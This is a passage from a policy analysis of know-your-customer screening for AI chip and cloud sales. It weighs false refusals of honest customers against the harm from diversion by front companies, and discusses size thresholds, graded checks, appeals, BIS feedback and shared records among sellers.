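If refusing an honest customer costs everyone involved a total of $1 million, refusing every flagged customer in the first row makes sense only if the average front would do more than $28 million of harm. A front that orders $100 million of servers for a weapons laboratory could plausibly do that much, but one that wants 20 chips probably wouldn't. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm, which depends on who ends up with the chips and what that user could get elsewhere.

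Refusing a sale may also prevent less harm than it seems to. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its demand among others. If half the refused fronts get their chips from another seller, the harm per front would have to be twice as large to justify the same refusals.

A lost sale hurts the seller immediately, while the public bears most of the harm from a diverted chip. So sellers would check too little without penalties, but heavy penalties may lead them to drop small customers they do not understand, as banks do. Small companies are also less likely to have audited accounts or a lawyer to answer questions.

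### Reducing wrong flags

#### Size thresholds

The simplest remedy is to check only the largest customers. In the invented example, checking only the 200 largest cuts the false flags from 499 to about ten, but it also halves the number of fronts caught, from 18 to nine. Heim and colleagues expect rules of this kind to have little effect on competition, because the rules would cover only customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Small firms and nearly all university groups would not be covered.

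A threshold would miss a front like Janford, the Florida company that allegedly sent 400 older chips to China. A threshold is also less useful against people who misuse finished models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that such misuse may not always take enough computing power to stand out to a cloud company. Two thresholds would probably be a better compromise than one, with a low one for a cheap check of name and ownership and a high one for detailed questions.

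#### Graded checks

Questioning a customer does much less harm than refusing one, so a provider should use a weak indicator only to decide whom to question. Suppose the provider asks all 517 flagged customers for an investor's confirmation and a statement from the data center. If this clears 95 per cent of the honest customers and wrongly clears one front in ten, about 16 fronts and 25 honest customers remain, few enough for a senior employee to study each case. Precision rises from 3.5 to 39 per cent.

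Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend a similar order for checking where chips are, with cheap methods first and on-site inspections only for buyers who are high-risk or where something looks wrong. They rate comparing an order with the customer's line of business as "low" in effectiveness, thorough KYC checks as "medium" and on-site inspections as "high". These ratings are judgements rather than measured rates, but they support treating a mismatch between the order and the business as a reason to question the customer rather than refuse the order.

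One method that Avellar and Grunewald assess could spare honest customers some of the paperwork. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply, which shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. They rate this as highly effective and not invasive, though nobody yet uses it for export checks. A young company could offer to accept such monitoring to make up for its short record. The method shows only where the chip is, so the seller would still have to ask who uses it.

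#### Appeal

A customer can correct a mistaken flag only if it knows about the flag. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, but a chip seller usually has no such duty and can tell a customer what is missing. The seller should name the evidence it wants, such as a lease or a lender's accounts, without explaining its whole scoring system, because that would also help front companies. Someone other than the employee who raised the flag should then review the customer's response.

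Companies on BIS's lists have formal ways to get off them. A company on the Unverified List can do so by letting officials complete their check, and one on the Entity List can ask the committee of government departments that runs the list to remove it. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so correcting a wrong listing is harder than making one. Leaving the Unverified List doesn't prove that a company was honest. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported one update in which BIS added 13 parties to that list and removed eight, one of which it moved to the Entity List.

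#### Feedback from the government

Sellers could set better rules if they knew whether their earlier suspicions were right. BIS partly addressed this in fiscal year 2023, when it sent American companies the first "red flag" letters, privately warning them about possible diversion. The letters help sellers find bad customers, but sellers still don't learn from them which flagged customers turned out to be fine.

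BIS could publish the results of its end-use checks for each warning sign, such as how many buyers at a shared address passed, without naming any company. The Office of Inspector General found that BIS has no real means of measuring how much its checks improve compliance, and that its software cannot sort targets by red flag. BIS would first have to make its specialists write down why they chose each buyer.

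#### Shared records

Records shared among sellers would make it harder for front companies to shop around. If each of five sellers independently catches 90 per cent of fronts, a front that tries all five has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting past at least one. If the other four followed the first seller's decision, the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

An honest company that one seller wrongly refuses can normally try the next, but under a shared system the 5 per cent of honest customers whom the first seller flags could be refused by every seller. Sellers should therefore share the evidence but each decide for themselves, and unresolved flags should expire on a set date. Sellers should also share clearances, so that an honest start-up does not have to prove five times who its investors are.

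Privacy law may limit how much sellers can pass on. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Independent auditors might reduce the problem. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, whose work could include confirming that sellers had done their KYC checks properly. No such accreditation exists yet. If it did, a customer could open its accounts and contracts to one auditor and show sellers only the result. The auditor could also compare how a seller had treated similar customers with different backgrounds.
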